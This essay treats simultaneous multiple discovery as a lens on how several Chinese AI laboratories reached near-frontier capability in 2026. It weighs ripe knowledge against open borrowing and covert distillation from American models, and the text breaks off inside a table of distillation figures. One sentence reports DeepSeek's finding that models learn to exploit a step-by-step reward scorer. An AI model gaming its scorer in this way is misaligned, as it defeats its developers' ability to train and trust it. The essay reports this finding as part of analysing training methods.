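# Simultaneous multiple discovery as evidence about where technological capability comes from

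## What a multiple discovery is, and what the Chinese laboratories did

A multiple discovery, or *multiple*, is a discovery or invention that two or more parties make independently, at the same time or years apart. A *singleton* is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one party ever made. Historians and sociologists, notably William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas and later Robert Merton, have collected multiples for about a century, mostly because a multiple seems to be evidence about the state of knowledge behind it. If several people could make the same discovery, whatever it required was presumably within reach of each of them.

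Commentators now make the same inference about artificial intelligence. During 2026 a handful of Chinese companies released AI models that came close to the best American ones, often within weeks of each other. Commentators took this pattern as a clue to where the capability came from, but they draw very different conclusions from it. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what "independently" means and on exactly what the companies did.

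The telephone is the stock example of multiple discovery. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application in Washington, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a formal notice of an invention still in development. Both documents mentioned sending speech by using a liquid to vary the resistance of a circuit. Historians still argue over whether Bell's side saw Gray's caveat, so the telephone may not be a perfect multiple.

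"Independent" can mean at least three things here, and the telephone case comes out differently on each.

- **No contact.** The parties exchanged nothing, directly or through go-betweens. This is the point in dispute between Bell's defenders and Gray's.
- **No shared source.** Two inventors who never meet may still have read the same paper or started from the same device, and their successes then have a common cause. Bell and Gray plainly fail this test, since both came to the telephone from work on sending several telegraph messages down one wire as musical tones.
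- **No knowledge that the thing had already been done.** Neither man had yet got a sentence down a wire when the papers went in, so neither could take courage from the other's success.

The last sense is easy to overlook. Someone who learns that a rival's machine works knows that the problem can be solved and that money spent on it need not be wasted, even if the rival reveals no technical details.

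### The releases of 2026

The table lists the main Chinese flagship releases of the year, along with some previews and smaller models that are relevant to the dating. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | Preview |
| By 15 June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Open-source release |
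| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Launch, with weights promised by 27 July |
| About 19 July | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | Alibaba | Preview |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Full model unveiled |
| 13 August | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | General release |
| Mid-August | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Launch to subscribers, weights to follow |
| 28 August | Hy4 preview | Tencent | Open-source preview |
| 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Launch of a smaller model on a new design |
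| September | MiMo-V2.6 | Xiaomi | Launch |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Launch, with weights on 4 November |
| 4 November | Hy4 | Tencent | Full release |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | General release, weights closed |
| 23 November | GLM-5.4 | Z.ai | Launch, weights to follow after safety work |

Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, reported the GLM-5.2 release on 15 June. For Kimi K3's release, Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, gives 16 July, while Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* gives Friday, which was the 17th. Gordon's article was published on Thursday evening in New York, which was Friday morning in Beijing, so the two dates probably refer to the same moment. Alibaba's preview came three days later, according to *Kimi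 K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* covers the full model's debut in August.

How tightly the releases cluster depends on which ones are counted. DeepSeek's dated list of its own releases (DeepSeek, 2026) includes V4 twice, as a preview in April and as the general release of V4-Pro in August. The general release falls within a tight group of summer releases, but the preview came out almost two months before GLM-5.2. The three days between Kimi K3 and the Qwen preview mostly reflect when the two companies chose to announce, since a model of 2.4 trillion parameters takes longer than that to train.

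More Chinese laboratories released models later in the summer and in the autumn. *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as a development of GLM-5.2, and Tencent (2026) released a preview of Hy4 two weeks later. Ishtiaque (2026), in *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China’s AI Push With 16 New Models*, counted sixteen Chinese releases in September alone, with the phone maker Xiaomi among the developers. Four more flagships have appeared since October. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives both dates for Moonshot's model, and Tencent (2026) announced the finished Hy4 on 4 November. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max entered limited preview on 11 November, five days before its general release. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop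 Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports the release of GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

The fourteen rows represent fewer than fourteen discoveries, because six companies account for all of them and several rows are the same model at two stages of development. For instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later phase of training, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

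The six companies are also not independent in every sense. They all knew that models at the level they were aiming for could be built, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling them. It is less clear how much contact the companies had with one another. Gordon names Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among Moonshot's backers, and all three train large models of their own. Owning shares in Moonshot doesn't mean exchanging technical secrets with it, but Alibaba's stake makes it hard to treat the two as unconnected companies that happened on the same result. The dispute is over whether the companies had a shared source, and of what kind.

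Another difference from the telephone is that Bell and Gray described the same mechanism, while the Chinese models resemble one another in their scores, which quite different mechanisms might produce. Calling this a multiple discovery therefore stretches the term a little. Several laboratories reached, close together in time, a level of performance that others had reached before them.

### How near the frontier they are

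One can state the gap in points or in months. For points, take a test and subtract. Artificial Analysis, a research firm, compiles an Intelligence Index from nine evaluations of economically useful tasks, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives the figures at K3's launch:

| Model | Developer | Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 |
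| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 |

A Chinese model's lag in months is the time between its release and that of the earliest leading closed model that did at least as well. How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Three points are a few weeks' lag in a fast year and perhaps a year's lag in a slow one. *Near-frontier* here means a few months behind the best released models on broad tests.

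In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed frontier models. NDTV reports that the two performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. This points to real narrowing. But the institute measured only cyber tasks, which NDTV doesn't mention, and the lag in finding and exploiting software flaws may differ from the lag in mathematics or office work.

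Cyber tests have also become a less suitable measure since then. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Metro Libre reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems on one hard security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Tencent and Alibaba made similar cuts to their training data. Cyber tests will now tend to overstate how far behind these models are in general.

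Other yardsticks rest on people's preferences. On Arena, a platform where users pick the better of two models' answers, Kimi K3 went straight to the top of the ranking for web-interface code with 1,679 points against Fable 5's 1,631, as Global Times' *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 shows China AI’s rise* records. The points are Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which a difference of $d$ points implies that the stronger side wins with probability

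$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 48 points therefore means winning about 57% of comparisons, a real but modest edge. On a second Elo ranking, which covers professional tasks in fields like finance and law, K3 had 1,668 points to Fable 5's 1,760, so Fable 5 would win about 63% of the time. K3 was ahead in one field but behind across a broader set, and Moonshot itself said at launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

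Companies' own claims and second-hand versions of them need more discounting than this. Gordon reports Moonshot as saying that K3 "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol and two other American models, but Prothom Alo's account shows that the sentence was only about tuning low-level code for graphics chips. Moonshot also reports that, in tests it ran itself, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

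The laboratories also differ in how close they came to the frontier, so it is too strong to say that several reached it together. Kimi K3 came within a few points of it in outside tests, and the others were further behind. Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena, behind Fable 5 and three of Anthropic's Opus models. Singh's (2026) *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* reports that Qwen4-Max placed sixth on Arena's coding board. Tencent's August preview came 23rd on the web-development ranking, and The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* reports that the company concedes that it trails the top closed systems in research mathematics and long coding jobs.

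All these comparisons use *released* models. Anthropic lets only a small number of organisations use Mythos 5, the model on which Fable 5 is based, and any laboratory may have a better model that it has shown to nobody. The Chinese laboratories are probably further behind what American companies have in-house than behind what they sell, though no public test can measure the in-house gap.

Still, the summer's results surprised close observers. Gordon writes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months.

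### What a model is made of

To ask where a model's capability came from is to ask several questions at once, because the capability has several ingredients:

- *architecture*, the design of the network and the way its layers pass information along;
- *data*, the text, code and images that the model learns from;
- *computing power*, the chips and the time on them;
- *training know-how*, the recipes, settings and software that turn the other things into a working model;
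- *learned behaviour*, the skills, style and habits that the finished model displays.

A model's architecture, training data and training methods may each have a different source. Kimi K3 is a good example because Moonshot has disclosed its architecture but not its training data or training methods. Three out of four of its attention layers (the parts that relate each word to the words before it) use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. Standard attention compares every new word with all the earlier ones, while this method keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the model reads. A second change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature matched a standard one on 20% less training compute. Moonshot published both methods before K3 appeared. About K3's training, it has said only that improved recipes and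 the new design together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous generation's.

Other laboratories have chosen different architectures. DeepSeek (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as having 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each word it reads and 16 billion for each word it writes. GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, which deepens the computation without adding parameters. Z.ai claims that this makes its roughly 750 billion parameters as effective as two or three trillion. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) credits the growing strength of Chinese models partly to architectural innovation of this kind. The claim is well supported for architecture, but it does not extend to data or learned behaviour, because a company with a novel design could still have taken a great deal of either from someone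 else.

One way capability can pass from one company to another is through the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further for their own purposes. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. Most of the Chinese models above are open-weight, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights closed. A copy of the weights includes the finished model and reveals its architecture, but it doesn't include the training data or the training recipe.

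The other route is *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, collects the answers, and then trains the student to find those answers likely. In the simplest version, with prompts $x_i$ and teacher's answers $y_i$, training adjusts the student's weights to make

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

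as small as possible. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, which any paying customer can get, and never touches the teacher's weights. What crosses over is learned behaviour. The student keeps its own architecture, and its developer still has to find the chips.

Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, and a company can also openly distill another company's model. Gordon mentions that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Distillation becomes contentious when a company does it covertly and against the terms set by the model's owner, as Anthropic and the US government accuse Moonshot of doing.

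### Three readings

On the *ripe-knowledge* reading, the ideas, tools and demand for a near-frontier model were so widespread by 2026 that several capable companies were likely to build one. On the *open-borrowing* reading, the laboratories caught up by learning from published papers, released models and code, and people who changed jobs, without secrecy or breach of terms. On the *hidden-source* reading, they caught up by covertly obtaining knowledge, model outputs, code or weights, mainly from American companies, and did not acknowledge doing so.

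A laboratory could design its own architecture, train with public tools, and take some of its model's behaviour from a rival's answers, though people tend to argue as if only one of these must be true of the whole model.

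## The view that parallel success shows ripe knowledge

The social scientists who argued from multiples to ripe knowledge also drew a conclusion about people, that no single inventor was essential.

The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber came to this argument through a dispute about heredity. *The Superorganic* (Kroeber, 1917) tries to separate what people inherit biologically from what they learn. Birds gave up a pair of forelimbs for wings over millions of years, while people built the aeroplane and kept their hands. Civilisation therefore grows without any change in the human body, and an invention is more a step in that growth than a feat of one brain. Alex Golub, who edited a 2013 abridgement of the essay, explains that, on this view, even a great invention takes root only in a culture prepared for it, where anyone of above-average intelligence may be able to make it. The standard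 illustration is Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection.

That summary combines two claims, that a culture is ready to make a discovery and that it is ready to use it, and the first can be true without the second. Gregor Mendel worked out the rules of heredity in 1865, but biologists took almost no notice until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported similar results. The culture of 1865 was ready enough for one man to make the discovery, even though it was nowhere near ready to use it. Only the first claim bears on where a capability comes from.

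### 148 cases and two factors

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas supplied the data for this argument. Their 1922 article, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, and Ogburn (1922) reprinted the list in *Social Change* the same year. Some entries give the same year for every discoverer, such as 1611 for Galileo, Fabricius, Scheiner and Harriot on sunspots, and 1845 for Adams and Le Verrier on Neptune. Others are multiples only in a loose sense, such as a doctrine about parallel lines that the list credits to Saccheri in 1733 and to Lobachevsky in 1840.

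Ogburn and Thomas explain invention by two factors, the supply of mental ability and the existing culture. They assume that inborn ability is distributed much the same way in every generation, so that any large population contains a few people as able as Newton. If that is right, ability can't explain why calculus arrived in the 1670s and not four centuries earlier. The mathematics that an able person could start from had changed in between.

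When two people make the same discovery, the ability it required was evidently not unique to either, and the similar timing suggests that something they shared had recently put it within reach. Ogburn argued that nobody could have built a streetcar from the material culture of the last ice age, but that people who had boats and steam engines were very likely to combine them. He thought the stock of inventions grows somewhat like money at compound interest, because each invention gives the next inventor more to work with, although the growth comes in jumps after something like steam power.

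The argument's weak point is its assumption that ability is constant. Inborn talent may well be constant, but inventors also need training, and the number of trained people can multiply in a decade. Someone who counts training as part of the culture can keep the argument intact, but "culture" then covers nearly everything except genes.

### Singletons as multiples that somebody forestalled

In a 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", the Columbia University sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog). Earlier writers had treated multiples as the curiosity that needed explaining, but on Merton's view singletons need a special explanation. The usual one is publication, because once the first discoverer publishes, everyone else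 working toward the same result stops, and the historical record shows one name.

This is a claim about discoveries that never happened, so direct evidence for it is hard to come by. Merton collected several indirect kinds.

The best cases for this view are rediscoveries of unpublished work, because the later discoverers could not have learned from it. Henry Cavendish kept many of his results to himself, and after his death other scientists made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Such discoveries seem to have been made only once until someone finds the unpublished work.

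A second kind is work that scientists sometimes abandon when it is nearly complete because a rival's paper has just appeared. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, mentions an American clearing house for biologists that existed partly to spare them this experience, which suggests that it was not rare. An editorial in *Science* described the distress of a researcher who is about to post a manuscript and learns that someone else has done the work. However, scientists have an obvious motive to say they were nearly finished, and the step they had left may have been the hard one.

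Merton also points to races for priority. He cites secrecy in the early stages of research, papers rushed out half-finished, and a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as their strongest motive after curiosity. They behaved as though somebody else would make the discovery if they did not. John Hedley Brooke, in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. This behavior shows what scientists believe, but a scientist may also hurry because he fears that a colleague will steal his idea, which he could fear whether or not the knowledge was ripe.

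One of Merton's own cases shows how easily discoveries with a common source can look independent. In 1884 Sigmund Freud was experimenting with cocaine and wrote to his fiancée that any number of other people might be doing the same. Before leaving to visit her, he suggested to his friend Leopold Königstein, an eye specialist, that the drug might numb the eye. When he returned, another friend, Carl Koller, had made the decisive experiments. Königstein then claimed to be a co-discoverer, and the two men chose arbitrators, one of whom was Freud. Freud had talked openly to both of them about cocaine, but we know this only because he described the episode in letters and in his autobiography. Without those accounts, it would look like a near-simultaneous discovery by two Viennese doctors.

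Merton still thought individuals mattered. On his account, a scientific genius such as Lord Kelvin or Freud makes discoveries that would otherwise have come later and taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make. Merton also saw value in the second and third discoverers. A discovery that one person publishes may go unnoticed, as Mendel's did, and other scientists are more likely to hear about it when several people make it. Repetition also helps confirm the result, though Merton adds that people have sometimes made the same mistake independently.

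Almost nothing could refute this hypothesis. Known multiples support it, and defenders can treat any singleton as a multiple that somebody forestalled. Some singletons could count against it, such as a discovery that lay unpublished or ignored for a century while many capable people worked on the same problem and missed it. But a defender can reply that the culture wasn't ripe yet. The explanation is circular unless ripeness can be measured independently of whether the discovery occurred.

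### Objections, and how far the replies go

The economist Jacob Schmookler, in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), complained that many supposed multiples are different inventions grouped under one noun. The Ogburn and Thomas list includes the Wright brothers and Samuel Langley among the claimants for "flying machine". Langley's unmanned models flew in 1896, but his full-sized aircraft fell into the Potomac in 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew with a pilot aboard and in control. The steamboat entry has five names and covers several quite different boats.

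The historian Edward Constant made a similar point about steam turbines in a 1978 article. Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both built steam turbines in the 1880s, but an engineer who had seen only one design could not have derived the other from it. De Laval sent a jet of steam against a single wheel, which had to spin extremely fast. Parsons let the steam expand through many wheels in turn, so that each could run more slowly.

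Ogburn and Thomas were aware of the difficulty. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 differed so much from Harvey's in 1616, and they marked other entries as doubtful. A more ambitious reply treats two discoveries as equivalent if they serve the same purpose for later researchers. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) apply this definition to more than 40 million journal articles. They look for papers that independently displace the same earlier work, meaning roughly that later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the old one. They find many such multiples and take them to support Merton's main idea, though not his statistical model.

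This reply works, but it weakens the evidence. Two papers may replace the same predecessor and contain quite different ideas, just as a Parsons turbine and a de Laval turbine both replace a piston engine. The more broadly a discovery is described, the easier it is to find multiples, and the less each one reveals about what the discoverers had in common. "A model within a few points of the best on an index" is about as broad as "flying machine". If the six Chinese companies had all hit on the same unusual design, that would be much better evidence of shared knowledge of some kind than the fact that they all scored well.

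The economist Don Patinkin raised a different objection. In "Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message" (1983), he considered the claim that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had found the theory of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* before Keynes or at the same time. Historians who knew Keynes's theory could find passages in the earlier work that resembled it. Patinkin argued that a scientist has made a discovery only if it is the central message of the work, something the author saw as important and built on. By that test, he concluded that neither Kalecki nor the Swedes had anticipated Keynes. The test excludes many multiples that exist mostly in hindsight. It may also exclude too many, because the ripe-knowledge reading is about what knowledge was available, and another group can still pick up a technique that appears only in an appendix.

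Then there is the word "inevitable". Merton himself allowed that inevitability holds only under conditions that nobody had identified very well. We know who made a discovery and rarely know how many others tried and failed, so we can't tell how many capable people must work on a problem before somebody is almost certain to solve it. Suppose that $n$ teams work on a problem for a year, and each has an independent chance $p$ of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

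$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If ten teams each have an independent one-in-ten chance of solving a problem in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. With three teams it is 27%. With ten teams there is also about a 26% chance that two or more succeed, which historians would later record as a multiple, and a 35% chance that none do. A multiple can therefore occur when a discovery was likely but not guaranteed. It shows that the discovery was within reach of the people who made it, but not how many others could have made it.

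Edward Sapir, a linguist and colleague of Kroeber's, offered a rival explanation for the same facts, which I think makes his criticism the deepest of the early ones.

 

Sapir observes in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917) that Kroeber had "shrewdly enough" taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories. If Kroeber had picked politics, he would have had to argue that Europe would have turned out much the same without Napoleon. Sapir thought people converge in science largely because the world they study is fixed. Anyone who looks for an eighth planet where the orbit of Uranus suggests one will find Neptune, whatever their culture. Their culture supplies the telescope and the mathematics, but their answers agree because they are observing the same sky. Agreement between two groups may therefore reflect the problem they worked on as much as the sources they worked from.

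### Fast followers

Nobody has applied Merton to the Chinese laboratories at length, but Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has built open models at the non-profit institute Ai2, describes them in very similar terms. He visited most of the leading ones in the spring of 2026, and in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* he calls them perfect fast followers. He finds that Chinese and American laboratories work with largely similar ingredients, since both have excellent scientists, large-scale data and fast chips. He says that building a good language model is mostly careful work on many parts that each improve the result a little, so a laboratory does well if its people will do the dull jobs and let a colleague's idea replace their own in the final model. He thinks Chinese laboratories have a slight advantage here, along with "abundant talent well-suited to solving problems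 with a proof of concept elsewhere".

Ogburn and Thomas would have recognised both of their factors in this. On the supply of ability, Lambert reports that a large share of the core contributors are students. Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose author travelled with him, adds that internships last one or even two years and give interns full access to data, computing power and systems. Most of these interns come from Chinese universities and have never studied abroad, so they are less likely to have brought the methods home from an American laboratory, although they read English easily and follow the field online all day.

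The best evidence about the state of the culture is how fast newcomers caught up. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025) that many Chinese companies had roughly matched the best open models in only six months. Some of them had not started work on large models until after DeepSeek's success. If a food-delivery company can do this in half a year, the necessary knowledge can't be very scarce. But anyone can download and study the open models they matched, so their speed could equally be explained by widespread knowledge or by learning from one company that shared its work.

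The proof of concept is the biggest difference from Merton's cases. The scientists who repeated Cavendish's work did not know that he had succeeded, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had. The followers' success therefore supports a weaker claim than Merton's, that a capable group could complete the remaining steps once somebody had shown that the goal was attainable. It doesn't show that the same groups would have got there at the same time on their own.

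Lambert leaves open whether Chinese models will always resemble American ones of three to nine months earlier. If the knowledge were equally available to everyone and all the laboratories were equally equipped, the Chinese ones should sometimes come first. A lag that always runs in the same direction suggests either that knowledge flows mostly one way or that the followers lack something else. They do lack something else, since every laboratory told Lambert that it was limited by its supply of Nvidia chips. One would therefore expect a steady lag even if they knew everything that their American rivals know.

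His account also complicates any claim that the companies are independent. Researchers move between them as freely as they do in California, and DeepSeek sets the technical direction that others follow. DeepSeek may be what Merton called a genius, equal to several ordinary laboratories, in which case the half-dozen successes are partly a single success by DeepSeek, whose work the others read closely. An employee of one of the laboratories disputed part of this picture in a comment under the article, writing that the companies are real rivals and that people had probably not wanted to show this to a visitor. The same caution applies to everything else the visitor heard, including the statement that laboratories build most of their training exercises in-house because the ones sold in China are poor.

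### Two reasoning models in one day

On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies presented *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5. Both companies had trained their models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The companies' papers, which both went onto the same preprint server on 22 January, described their methods as well as their scores, so this case can be examined more closely.

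Both companies had a starting point in OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that results improved with more training and with more time to think. It included a few complete chains of thought as examples, but hid the full chains from customers and did not disclose the algorithm, scoring method, data or model size. Moonshot and DeepSeek each showed an early reasoning model in November, about two months later, as did Alibaba.

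The methods in the two papers have a common core. To learn from a score, a system needs to know whether the score was better than expected. The usual approach trains a second network, the *value network*, to predict the expected score. Both companies did without one. They had the model answer the same question several times and compared each answer with the average of its group. If the answers earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then DeepSeek weights answer $i$ by

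$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

while Moonshot uses $r_i-\bar r$ without the division. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and the others less likely. Each company adds a term to stop the model from changing too much in one step, and the two terms differ.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | Thousands (none for the trial version, R1-Zero) | A small set |
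| Checking of mathematical answers | Fixed rules | A trained model that reasons before it judges |
| Standard of comparison | Average of a group of answers | Average of a group of answers |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Weights | Open | Closed |

Both groups also rejected *process reward models*, which score every step of a solution rather than only the final answer, and *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a program explores many branching continuations, as the Go program AlphaGo did. DeepSeek reports that it tried both and found that a correct step is hard to define and check, that models learn to exploit a step-by-step scorer, and that the tree of possible sentences is far too large to search. Moonshot presents the absence of both methods as a virtue of its design, because a model with enough room to write can try a path,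 notice the error and turn back within one long text. Moonshot also suspected that a value network would do harm by penalising wrong turns from which the model might have recovered.

These shared rejections are more informative than the shared successes. OpenAI's well-known 2023 paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, favoured scoring each step, and many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on something similar or on tree search. The two Chinese groups thus both rejected methods that the public literature tended to favour. Sapir would explain this by saying that the methods are worse at this scale, so any competent group that tried them would drop them. Word might also have passed between the companies, or reached both from elsewhere. The papers aren't enough to settle which explanation is right, but the groups gave different reasons and checked mathematics in different ways, which is some evidence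 that they weren't both just following the same recipe.

The pair only partly meets the ordinary tests of independence. Given the dates, neither company can have copied the other's finished paper. But both knew that a reasoning model could be built, because o1 was on sale, and they shared much of the same published background. DeepSeek had described its group-average method in February 2024, and that November Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 published *Tülu 3*, which used reinforcement learning to train a model on problems with checkable answers. The pair is good evidence that by the autumn of 2024 more than one group that had seen o1's announcement could turn an ordinary strong model into a reasoning model, but not that either would have done so without the announcement.

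It also concerns only the last stage of training. Reinforcement learning needs a strong starting model, and neither paper fully describes the data used to train its own. When DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, the result scored 47.0% on the same mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained that model on answers from R1, the result scored 72.6%. A company with a modest model could therefore get further by imitating a stronger one than by repeating the discovery, and an outsider could not tell from the score alone which it had done.

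## The view that parallel success shows a hidden common source

If a company gains more by imitating a strong model than by repeating the discovery behind it, several companies could catch up at the same time by imitating the same model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic attributes the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "in significant part" to capabilities extracted from American models.

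The argument starts from a shortage of chips. American export controls limit which processors Chinese companies can buy, and people at every laboratory Nathan Lambert visited told him they were short of them. An article from *The Economist*, carried by Mint in February 2026, explains why the shortage should hurt more than it used to. Laboratories once improved their models mainly by training them on more text. Now they rely on reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power on failed attempts, and they pay experts, such as mathematicians, to write out solutions for the model to learn from. A company that asks an American model to do the tasks can collect finished solutions without running the failed attempts or paying the experts, and it can keep its own chips for training.

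Several companies could do this without talking to each other. An American official told *The Economist* that "a cottage industry" of small Chinese firms runs coordinated distillation for customers and conceals their identities.

On this view, several companies short of chips succeeded within a few months of one another because they learned from the answers of a shared teacher model, which is a simpler explanation than each solving much the same hard problems alone. It also explains why they seldom lead, since nobody can query a model before its owner makes it available. Merton's cocaine story is a precedent, because Koller and Königstein would look like independent discoverers if Freud had not written down that he talked to both.

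But a shared source explains the successes only if the companies had it and it was strong enough to make the difference between success and failure.

### Answers, secrets and weights

A company could covertly take a rival's model outputs, its trade secrets and code, or its model weights. The public evidence for each is very different.

A model's answers are the easiest to get. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China, so a laboratory there has to go through somebody else. Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests over thousands of fraudulent accounts and replace any that are banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Any single prompt may look harmless, but Anthropic says a campaign becomes apparent when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations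 on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The laboratories can train a student model to reproduce Claude's replies, or have Claude invent tasks for the student to practise on. They can also have Claude grade the student's work, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. A student trained this last way learns from its own attempts and gets only the grades from Claude, so it isn't imitating Claude in the ordinary sense.

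The public record on trade secrets includes the criminal conviction of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking card. Prosecutors said that a young Chinese company, Rongshu, offered him the post of chief technology officer during this period. In 2023 he founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

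In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

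A single employee carried a lot of valuable material out of Google over a year. Nothing in the case links that material to DeepSeek, Moonshot or any of the other laboratories with near-frontier models. Most of it was about building and running large clusters of chips, which would help a company that has the chips, but the company would still need to know how to train a good model.

None of the accusations below is that a Chinese laboratory stole a model's weights, which would be the most complete thing to steal. When Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, told *The Economist* that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models, he was describing distillation. The accusations also give some reason to doubt that the laboratories had the weights. A company with a copy of Claude could run it on its own machines and generate as many answers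 as its chips allowed, so it would have little need for 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

### The accusations in order

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. It later told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to Just Security.

Anthropic has published the largest numbers. In a February statement, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, it also accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. According to the letter, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Alibaba's campaign took place between 22 April and 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts.

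| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
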